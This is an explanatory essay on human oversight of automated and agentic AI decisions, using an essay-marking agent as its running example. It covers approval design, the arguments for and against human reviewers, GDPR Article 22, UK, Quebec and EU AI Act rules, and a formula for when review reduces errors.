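Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with the patterns companies have the least reason to adopt voluntarily. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few report whether the agent's sandbox, the closed-off environment it works in, is still secure.

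If the marking agent asked the teacher to approve each of six steps on each of 90 essays, the teacher would face 540 requests and would soon stop reading them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests deciding when to interrupt based on whether the action can be undone, how many other people or systems it affects, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, what the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before in that setting. The marking agent could then read the essays without approval but would need it before emailing parents.

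These criteria fit Horvitz's formula quite well. Actions that can't be undone or that affect many people have a higher threshold, and there is less reason to trust the agent's confidence figure when an action is unfamiliar.

The timing of approval also matters. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of usability problems, recommends letting people review and edit a plan before the agent starts, and pause, stop or roll back the work once it is under way. A teacher with two Patels in the class could spot the mistake in a plan to "match files to students by surname". Once the agent has finished, the same mistake might be hard to find among hundreds of log entries.

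Participants in that study did get long, uniform logs, although they wanted different amounts of detail. The recommended alternative is to show milestones and collapse routine actions, which the user can expand. This makes a log easier to read, but the designer has to decide in advance what counts as routine. If the designer treats file matching as routine, the interface will hide the step that went wrong. For this agent, a more useful summary might show each student's name beside the name written on the essay.

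### Are the guidelines too general to help?

One objection to advice like "negotiate shared control" is that people can agree with it and still disagree about what to build. The advice on irreversible actions has the same problem. For example, people could disagree about whether entering a student's mark is reversible. A teacher can change the mark in the database at any time, but correcting a fail doesn't undo the distress of a student who has already seen it, and a student whose mark was sent to a university may already have lost a place there.

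Guidelines can also conflict. Microsoft recommends making results easy to dismiss and correct, while IBM recommends adding friction to slow people down at important decisions. Li and colleagues found a conflict even within the Microsoft set. Most participants preferred a polite writing assistant, but some thought a blunt one was more confident and capable, so choosing a tone for social reasons can mislead people about how accurate the assistant is.

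Zhu and colleagues offer 14 principles for agents, based on 106 research papers, and one is to put consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy. They argue that people can learn to correct for predictable errors but not for random ones. Suppose one marking program gets 12 essays in 90 wrong, all of them among the 15 shortest, and another gets only 8 wrong but scatters them through the pile. A teacher who knows the first program's pattern can reread 15 essays and has a chance of catching all 12 errors. With the second program, the teacher would have to reread all 90. The consistent program is better if the teacher has time to reread 15 essays, but the more accurate one is better if nobody reviews the marks. A school therefore needs to know how much checking will happen before it can use the principle to choose between them.

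Defenders of guidelines don't expect them to settle every case. Weisz and colleagues leave it to designers to judge whether a principle applies, and Microsoft provides a workbook in which teams prioritise Amershi and colleagues' guidelines for their own product. Zhu and colleagues agree that principles alone are not enough, but argue that they work as a checklist for evaluation. For "shared control", for example, evaluators would check whether users can inspect, interrupt, override and redirect the agent.

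Three evaluators scored how well nine products followed the guidelines, on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT averaged +1.14 and the companion app Character.ai −0.36. Across the products, the guideline on preventing unhealthy dependency scored worst, at −1.22. With so few evaluators, the exact scores don't mean much, but the exercise identified a specific weakness that a benchmark of completed tasks would have missed.

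A checklist works well for finding missing controls. An evaluator can see in a few minutes that the marking agent has no pause button, or that pausing it leaves half the class without marks. It is much harder to tell by inspection whether a teacher would know when to pause it. In the swapped-files case, both essays have plausible marks and the log shows that every step succeeded, so the teacher has no obvious reason to stop the agent before it emails the parents.

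## Why keep a human reviewer in high-stakes assessment?

A pause button won't help a teacher who has no way of noticing that a marking agent swapped two files, so the school might wonder why it asks a teacher to check the marks at all. Supporters of human review give five main reasons. A reviewer can correct errors, weigh circumstances that the system ignores, take responsibility for the decision, listen to the person it affects, and make the public more willing to accept it. Only the first reason depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. The other four can hold even if the reviewer misses most errors, but they require time, authority or information that many reviewers don't have.

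### Correcting errors

The argument from error correction has three premises: the system makes mistakes, a person can recognise some of them, and that person corrects more judgements than they spoil. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used software called MIDAS that could act without human review. It flagged people for fraud, sent them automated questionnaires, charged them and, if they didn't answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Many of the questionnaires went to mailboxes that people rarely checked. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

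Those figures support human review, but they don't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with. An agency that is wrong about 44 of every 100 people it accuses still has a very bad process.

The main objection to keeping a human reviewer is that people are often worse judges than the machine. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject, and the rules have usually done as well or better. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while two experts may disagree about a case and one expert may disagree with their own earlier verdict.

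*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) collects evidence of this from criminal justice. Judges had to follow the US federal sentencing guidelines, a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court gave them more discretion in 2005. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. In two studies of probation officers, overrides made a risk assessment tool less accurate. Another study, of domestic violence cases, estimated that following a machine's forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%.

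Defenders can reply that a reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the machine to improve its results, as long as the reviewer catches errors it makes. A teacher who would mark 70 essays in 100 correctly could still improve on software that gets 80 right, by changing only the marks where the software has plainly misread the handwriting. But reviewers may not be this selective. If the teacher corrects 8 of the software's 20 wrong marks and spoils 4 right ones, 16 errors remain. If the teacher spoils 9, there are 21, and the school would do better to skip the review.

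### Weighing circumstances that the system ignores

An automated judgement can be correct by the system's own standard and still be unsuitable for a particular person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available. The estimate may be sound for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Similarly, marking software might correctly give 5 to an unfinished essay with no record that a fire alarm interrupted the student. That score doesn't determine whether the student should receive a 5 or sit the test again.

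*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. A system trained on past essays generalises from them. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a three-factor test for data-driven rules, covering individualization, uncertainty and harm. A school that used this test might let software choose a student's spelling exercises but check much more carefully a mark that would make the student repeat a year.

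Huq objects that people generalise too. A teacher who thinks "students who write this little haven't prepared" is also applying a statistical rule, probably one based on worse statistics. Designers could give the software a record of fire alarms. Exceptions can also be unfair. If the teacher happens to know that one student was ill, that student may get a better mark than another who was just as ill but told nobody.

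However, Huq accepts that individual evidence matters for some decisions, and explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because the friend would have seen red if the screen had been red, while the owner would have made the same bet either way.

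Statistical evidence like the owner's may be good enough for a prediction. A school can use past results to guess who will need extra lessons. But punishment can only deter people if it depends on what they did. If the school punishes a student for cheating because 90% of students with similar essays cheated, an honest student gains nothing by being honest. Huq doesn't think this supports a general right to a human decision, since governments mostly use machine learning for predictions and a machine can use individual evidence too.

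The best reply to Huq is that designers can't list every relevant fact in advance, and a person can recognise the ones they missed. But the reviewer has to learn of those facts first. A teacher who sees only the essay and its score of 5 won't know about the fire alarm, so the argument holds only if the reviewer has contact with the student or a fuller file, enough time to use it, and permission to depart from the marking rules.

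A high catch rate doesn't show that a reviewer weighs circumstances well. If an evaluator's answer key gives the unfinished essay a 5, a teacher who overrides that score to allow for the alarm is marked wrong. The evaluator could account for the circumstances in the key, but then somebody has already weighed them, which was supposed to be the reviewer's job.

### Holding someone responsible

Another common argument is that somebody must answer for a serious decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that society can hold a human expert legally and ethically accountable, but not an algorithm. It adds that giving people the AI's advice first can make them worse at using their final say. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) says that US policymakers are quickly making human review their default safeguard,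 assuming that it keeps accountability intact.

However, the person who takes the blame may have had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish agrees that the operators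 made the accident worse. But the designers had built a control room that misled them, and the managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Crootof and colleagues describe a more recent case, the 2017 collision of the US destroyer *John McCain* with another ship, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system had let steering control pass from one station to another, and the on-screen notice was too small for the helmsmen to see that the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

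A teacher could end up in a similar position. If a school allows one hour for 90 essays, the teacher has 40 seconds for each. When a parent complains about an essay wrongly scored 5, the log records that the teacher approved the score, but not who bought the software or decided that an hour was enough.

Defenders can answer that this is a reason to assign responsibility properly, not to abandon it. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold reviewers responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) notes that failures are often outside the reviewer's control and recommends that the law recognise this instead of finding a scapegoat. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the person in the loop to people outside it, because those people make many of the choices that determine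 whether an AI product is safe.

Accountability concerns what happens after an error, so it doesn't depend directly on the share of errors reviewers catch. A surgeon can be accountable for an operation that went wrong. But holding reviewers responsible for an error they had no real chance of preventing only hides the people who could have prevented it.

### Being heard

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron warned that automated government decisions were undermining two old protections: notice of what the state intends to do and a chance to answer. She recommended that officials who hear appeals explain in detail why they relied on a computer's decision. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban later argued for a right to contest AI decisions. They observe that lawyers commonly justify hearings as a way to improve accuracy, but people may also value having a say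 even when it doesn't change the result.

The accuracy argument relies on people knowing things about themselves that the system doesn't. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq replies that a single case like Taylor's can mislead, because a right to human review also affects decisions about everyone else. Reviewers cost money and can make errors of their own. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives an example from schools, where most appeals might come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades. Suppose the software marks 100 essays and gets 20 wrong. Ten families appeal, but only two of their marks are wrong, and a sympathetic teacher raises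 all ten. Even if the teacher corrects those two, the other eight are now too high, so the class has 26 wrong marks instead of 20.

Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A person who applies for welfare may have to watch a powerful stranger go through their failings, and the stranger may dislike them. Some people might prefer a machine, which is at least impersonal.

Appeals are still needed, but these are good reasons to design them carefully. A school could allow marks to go down as well as up, and recheck a random sample of essays from students who didn't appeal. A low average error rate doesn't help someone in Taylor's position if nobody has the authority to open her file. A student who objects can also point the teacher to the paragraph that the software misread, so a teacher who would miss most errors alone may still catch that one.

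A hearing is worth having only if the reviewer can change the result, listen to the person and give reasons. Giving reasons is difficult if the software doesn't provide any. A teacher who invents an explanation for the software's mark of 5 is only rationalising it. It is more honest to reread the essay, decide on a mark and defend that mark to the student.

### Winning public acceptance

People may also reject decisions that no person took part in. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. However, it mattered far more whether the data had been collected for that decision or combined by a third party. A school that wants parents to trust its marks might therefore gain more by handling student data carefully than by adding a reviewer.

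The obvious objection is that people can accept a bad process and reject a good one. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city went back to human decisions under pressure from residents and then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Huq also suggests that the wish for a human decision-maker may fade, and that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation.

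On the other hand, even an accurate tool can't find pipes if residents won't accept it. It may be worth keeping a person involved if residents would otherwise reject a good system. Some evidence suggests that being heard has wider benefits, too. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people were more likely to obey the law after an official had listened to them, although Huq notes that other researchers have recently challenged the finding.

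Public acceptance depends mostly on people being able to see the review and on the institution describing it honestly. A reviewer can reassure people without catching any errors, which makes this the easiest of the five arguments to abuse. If a school tells parents that a teacher checks every mark but allows only 40 seconds per essay, the parents are trusting a check that hardly exists.

### Would a better machine serve people better?

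Huq concludes that none of these considerations justifies a general right to a human decision. People already choose the training data and the criteria, so such a right could only require a person to exercise judgement after the machine has classified somebody. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so about 70% of the students given a 70% chance of passing should pass.

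Repairing the software helps everyone it judges. If it marks second-language writers too harshly, a successful appeal corrects one mark, while retraining could correct hundreds. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises Huq's aim as better machines instead of human substitutes, but adds that he doesn't want to automate everything and accepts that people may do some tasks better. His argument covers decisions that officials make in large numbers, with enough past data for good predictions, and excludes many matters that now go to trial.

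Calibration is a property of the whole set of decisions. If software reports 80% confidence in each of 100 marks and 20 turn out to be wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, but 20 students still have the wrong mark. They need someone who can change it. Huq worries that letting a reviewer do so could harm other students more than it helps these 20, and only evidence about reviewers can settle whether it would.

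Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that human flaws don't make machines the better choice. They say automated systems rely too much on what they can count, which changes the decision itself. A school that wants good writing may end up rewarding long sentences and rare words. They also think decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle. Yet they accept that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. Their argument therefore supports having a teacher mark the essay from the start more strongly than it supports having a teacher approve the software's score.

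### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green's objection is to the policies themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and made an argument that has four steps:

1. The policies rely on people to oversee an algorithm's decisions and prevent harm.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight that the policies assign to them.
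3. The policies therefore leave the algorithm's faults in place, but give officials a false sense of security about using it and make it look legitimate.
4. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the human overseer and avoid accountability.

If Green is right, a useless review is worse than no review. Suppose a school knows that some marking software gets 20 essays in 100 wrong and would normally refuse to buy it. The school buys it because the vendor promises that teachers will check every mark. If the teachers then catch only 2 of the 20 errors, 18 essays in 100 still get the wrong mark. The teachers slightly reduce the errors in each batch, but the school might not be using the software without the promise of their review.

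The second step depends on how often reviewers catch errors in practice, which experiments and field studies can measure. This step most weakens the argument that reviewers correct errors. It weakens the argument for fair appeals less, because the person affected helps to find the mistake. The argument from public acceptance has a different problem, because the more a reviewer reassures people, the easier it is to introduce a bad system.

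Defenders of oversight, such as Gaube and colleagues, concede that reviewers can miss errors and add new ones, and that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They argue that institutions have to organise oversight deliberately, by choosing particular people for it, training them and giving them time. Institutions should also spread the work over several layers, so that one person corrects individual outputs, another looks for patterns over weeks, and a third enforces the rules.

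In a school system, a teacher would check individual essays while an analyst looked for bias across thousands of them. A compliance officer could then order the vendor to retrain the software.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight also depends on relationships between people. Teachers learn to judge essays partly by discussing difficult ones with colleagues. If a confident-looking score makes those discussions seem unnecessary, teachers may gradually lose some of the expertise they need to question the score. Banks also recommends that professionals and developers work together, because reviewers alone have repeatedly failed to prevent bias.

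This answers Green's objection only where institutions provide the people, training and time. A policy that only requires a teacher to review each mark provides none of them. Green would require an agency to show that its human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

### Which role should the reviewer have?

Policies rarely say what the reviewer is for. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person can have several at once. They also describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see something that an algorithm does badly and add a person who does it well, assuming that their strengths will combine. But working with the algorithm changes the person's job and creates new ways to fail.

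| Role | Why the person is there | What a teacher might do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, bias or unsuitable results | Change a wrong 5 to a 7 |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system in an emergency | Mark by hand when the software fails |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | Explain to a student why the essay earned a 5 |
| Dignitary | To show respect for the person judged | Discuss a failing mark face to face |
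| Accountability | To bear legal or moral responsibility | Sign the results and answer for them |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has addressed the risk | Appear in the policy as "the reviewer" |
| Friction | To slow the system down | Approve each fail separately |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a human job | Keep a marking post |
| Interface | To help people use the system | Explain the score report to parents |

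The teacher needs different things in each role. To correct errors, the teacher must be able to change the mark. To justify a mark, the teacher needs to know how the software arrived at it, but doesn't necessarily need the power to change it. A teacher who is there only to take the blame needs neither that knowledge nor that power. "A teacher must review each mark" could describe any of these roles, so the software team doesn't know what to build and nobody can tell afterwards whether the policy worked.

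Roles can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a human judge might be worth keeping in criminal sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, because a judge can show defendants respect and give them reasons. That argument does not apply to an air defence system intercepting a missile. People also sometimes cite one role to hide their interest in another. For example, professionals who want to protect their jobs may say that they are needed to catch errors. If errors are the concern, the government could instead require more accurate software, which might mean fewer jobs.

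Regulators who don't want to define the human reviewer's role themselves could require designers to state what they expect the reviewer to do. Crootof and colleagues propose lighter scrutiny for designers who explain this well, and fines for those who refuse or give a false account. A company selling marking software "with teacher oversight" would then have to say whether it expected teachers to find wrong marks. If it did, the school could ask how teachers were expected to find them in 40 seconds.

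## What does the law require of the reviewer?

Lawmakers have mainly used two techniques to keep people involved in automated assessment. Data protection laws give individuals rights against decisions that a machine makes alone. A student who objects to a mark, for example, would turn to these laws. The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself. Companies that build high-risk systems must make human oversight possible, and organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

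### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan or a failed school-leaving exam would probably qualify, but a score on a weekly spelling quiz wouldn't.

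The EU Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a ban, so it applies even if the person never objects. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. A decision may fall outside Article 22 if a human reviewer takes part before it is made. If nobody does, the affected person may be able to demand a human review afterwards.

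Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated, and so falls under the ban, if the human review is only a token gesture, such as clicking Approve. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A teacher who reads each essay and can change any mark would probably meet this test, but one who sees only a list of scores, or needs the vendor's permission to alter one, probably wouldn't.

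### When the score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) concerned what happens when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders an estimate of how likely someone is to repay. A lender turned down an applicant after getting a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for details. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

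The Court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another party draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's decision counted, SCHUFA would have no duties to the applicant under Article 22, and the lender might not know enough about the score to explain it.

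The ruling concerned contracts and sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. But by the same reasoning, if a company sends marks to a school and the school almost always enters them unchanged, a 5 from the company may already be the decision, even with a teacher at the end of the process.

The EU may still amend Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, to present automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that member states had dropped the rewrite, and Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later draft restated the individual's right.

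The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps one proposed change, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. A lender with plenty of trained clerks could then still argue that automation was "necessary" for its loan contracts.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations with the European Parliament could begin only after the Parliament settled its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions adopt a new text.

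### The UK's change from a ban to safeguards

The UK has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

An organisation can now make most significant decisions by machine alone if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, calls the new arrangement "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

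The new law also puts the test for the reviewer into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The parallel rules for law enforcement use the same wording, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The statute doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations listing cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

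The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published on 31 March, gives more detail. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* notes that the draft gives "decision" a wide meaning. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains to employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. On that reading, a teacher who looks at an essay only after an appeal provides one of the safeguards, but the original mark was still solely automated. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Hogan Lovells reported that the final guidance was due in the summer.

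These rules give organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. A British school that admits its teachers barely look at the marks can keep using the software, but owes every student the safeguards. If it describes the same check as meaningful, it avoids the safeguards. In the EU it would gain more, because it would escape the ban. The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) by the ICO, the British regulator, reports that the regulator already has evidence of organisations applying meaningful involvement inconsistently.

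### Quebec's right to put a case to a person

Quebec allows decisions made exclusively by automated processing, but since September 2023, a business or public body there that makes one has had to tell the person concerned. If the person asks, the organization must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also give the person a chance to put their case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision.

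A school in Montreal could still release marks without anyone reading the essays. Like any review on appeal, the rule therefore does little for students who don't suspect an error. The legislation also doesn't define "exclusively", so a school could argue that a teacher's quick click exempts its marks from the rule.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes its oversight duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems used in education, employment and credit that are listed in Annex III, such as software that marks exams. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires designers to build such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The law doesn't require a human in the loop for every case, and a provider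 could propose that a person monitor the system with the power to step in.

Whatever the arrangement, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. Microsoft's first two guidelines cover the first requirement. To help with monitoring, marking software could alert the school if average marks suddenly fall after an update.

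The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A paragraph in the manual and a reminder on the screen might satisfy this duty, but awareness may not change what a reviewer does. The students in Skitka's study often followed their automated aid despite a warning that it could be wrong.

Third, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If a marking screen shows "0.8" beside the mark of 5, a teacher could read it as an 80% chance that the mark is right, or as the share of the marking criteria that the essay met. The number needs a label that makes clear which it is.

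Overseers must be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all in a particular situation. A Change button provides only part of this freedom. If the school questions every teacher who departs from the software more than twice a week, teachers may be reluctant to use the button.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. What counts as safe depends on the task. For example, a marking agent that stops midway can leave half the class without results.

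The AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person alone would reject 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 36% of false matches pass both checks (0.6 × 0.6), so together they stop 64%. If the same blurred image misleads both, the second person adds much less. The pair will also reject more true matches, almost 10% if each alone wrongly rejects 5%.

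This two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refused entry. Police still may not use a match from recorded footage as the sole basis for a decision that harms someone's legal position.

### The provider builds the controls and the deployer staffs them

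The AI Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. In the marking example, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the school or exam authority. The provider must build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must notify the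 provider and the authorities and suspend use.

This division can leave a gap in the rules on time and workload. The software company doesn't decide how many essays each teacher gets. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources to carry out the provider's measures, and sets no minimum time per case. A student could argue that 40 seconds per essay isn't "necessary support", but the text doesn't settle the point. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the staffing duty kept its wording after lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026.

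### When the high-risk duties apply

The EU has postponed these duties, so neither the software company nor the school has to comply with them yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety legislation. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of such products. This regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, whereas the GDPR amendment is still a proposal.

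The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). A system that conforms to an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so companies want to know the standard before they design a product.

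A company that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

A weaker training duty already applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Since the 2026 amendment, they only have to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. A school could meet this duty with a course that some of its markers didn't understand. When the high-risk rules apply, it will also have to show that the people it assigned to oversight are competent.

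### A clerk who approves nearly every score

Suppose a clerk at a lender receives 300 loan applications a day, each with a score and a recommendation. The clerk is trained and allowed to change any recommendation, but spends about six seconds on each application and changes three recommendations a day. If a court or regulator decided that this wasn't meaningful involvement, the consequences would depend on which law applied.

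| Law | Consequence for the lender | What the applicant can expect |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | It needs one of the three exceptions | Under the contract or consent exception, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | It may usually continue if it provides the safeguards | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
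| Quebec's privacy legislation | It may continue if it tells the applicant | The reasons on request, and a chance to put their case to an employee who can review it |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | It may have breached its duty to assign a competent and supported overseer | Notice that the lender uses a high-risk system |

The clerk's training and formal authority help the lender, but six seconds is hardly enough time to consider all the relevant data. If a credit agency supplied the scores, the lender's 99% agreement with them would also be evidence of strong reliance under SCHUFA. The agency's scoring could then come under Article 22 as well.

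However, a high approval rate doesn't prove that the review is empty. Suppose independent experts reassess the 300 applications and find that the system got three wrong. The clerk's three changes might have corrected all of them. If the experts find 15 errors, the clerk's changes corrected at most 20% of them. The approval rate is 99% in both cases, so the lender can't tell them apart without knowing the correct answers.

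Screen records would show whether the clerk opened the application or only saw the score. Staff policies and emails might show whether managers discouraged overrides. The three changed cases would show whether the clerk used information that the software lacked. The lender could test the clerk more directly by inserting applications with recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the clerk corrects. It would also have to include correct recommendations, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every error.

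None of these laws expressly requires anyone to run such a test. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it complies, and the 2018 guidelines advise it to record how far people are involved and at what stage. A log entry showing that the clerk approved an application at 10:42 records involvement, but not whether the clerk looked for an error. The UK and Quebec rules don't set a minimum catch rate either.

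The AI Act comes closer, because providers will have to declare how accurate their systems are. But that figure describes the software's output before the clerk sees it. Public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that use credit scoring, will have to describe their oversight measures in an impact assessment, which isn't the same as testing them. Their logs might show how often reviewers override the system, but not how often they should have.

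A regulator could still argue that showing people "effectively" oversee a system requires measuring whether they notice its mistakes. The technical standards could make that expectation explicit. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers providers' internal quality management.

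## When does a reviewer reduce errors?

Whether a lender's clerk or a teacher improves on the software depends on three numbers: how often the software is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of its correct judgements the reviewer makes wrong. The calculation is simplest for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether an essay passes, because changing a wrong answer always makes it right.

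Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the wrong-override rate. The reviewer misses a share 1 − c of the AI's errors, which leaves e × (1 − c). The reviewer also spoils a share f of its correct judgements, which adds (1 − e) × f. Together these give:

Error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without a reviewer, the error rate is simply e. Review therefore reduces errors only if the errors it removes, e × c, outnumber those it adds, (1 − e) × f. Rearranging gives the condition:

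c / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the number of correct AI judgements for each wrong one. An AI that is wrong in 10% of cases makes nine correct judgements for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong judgement as a correct one. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

Suppose the software judges 1,000 essays and gets 100 wrong. A teacher reviews them all, correcting half of the errors but spoiling 5% of the correct results. That removes 50 errors and adds 45, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. At five minutes per essay, the teacher spends about 83 hours reducing the number of errors by five.

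The school then buys better software that gets only 20 of the 1,000 wrong. The same teacher corrects 10 and spoils 49 of the other 980, so 59 results (5.9%) are wrong after review, almost three times as many as without the teacher. The teacher is as good as before, but there are fewer errors to catch and more correct results to spoil. For this teacher, review stops helping once the software's error rate drops below about 9%.

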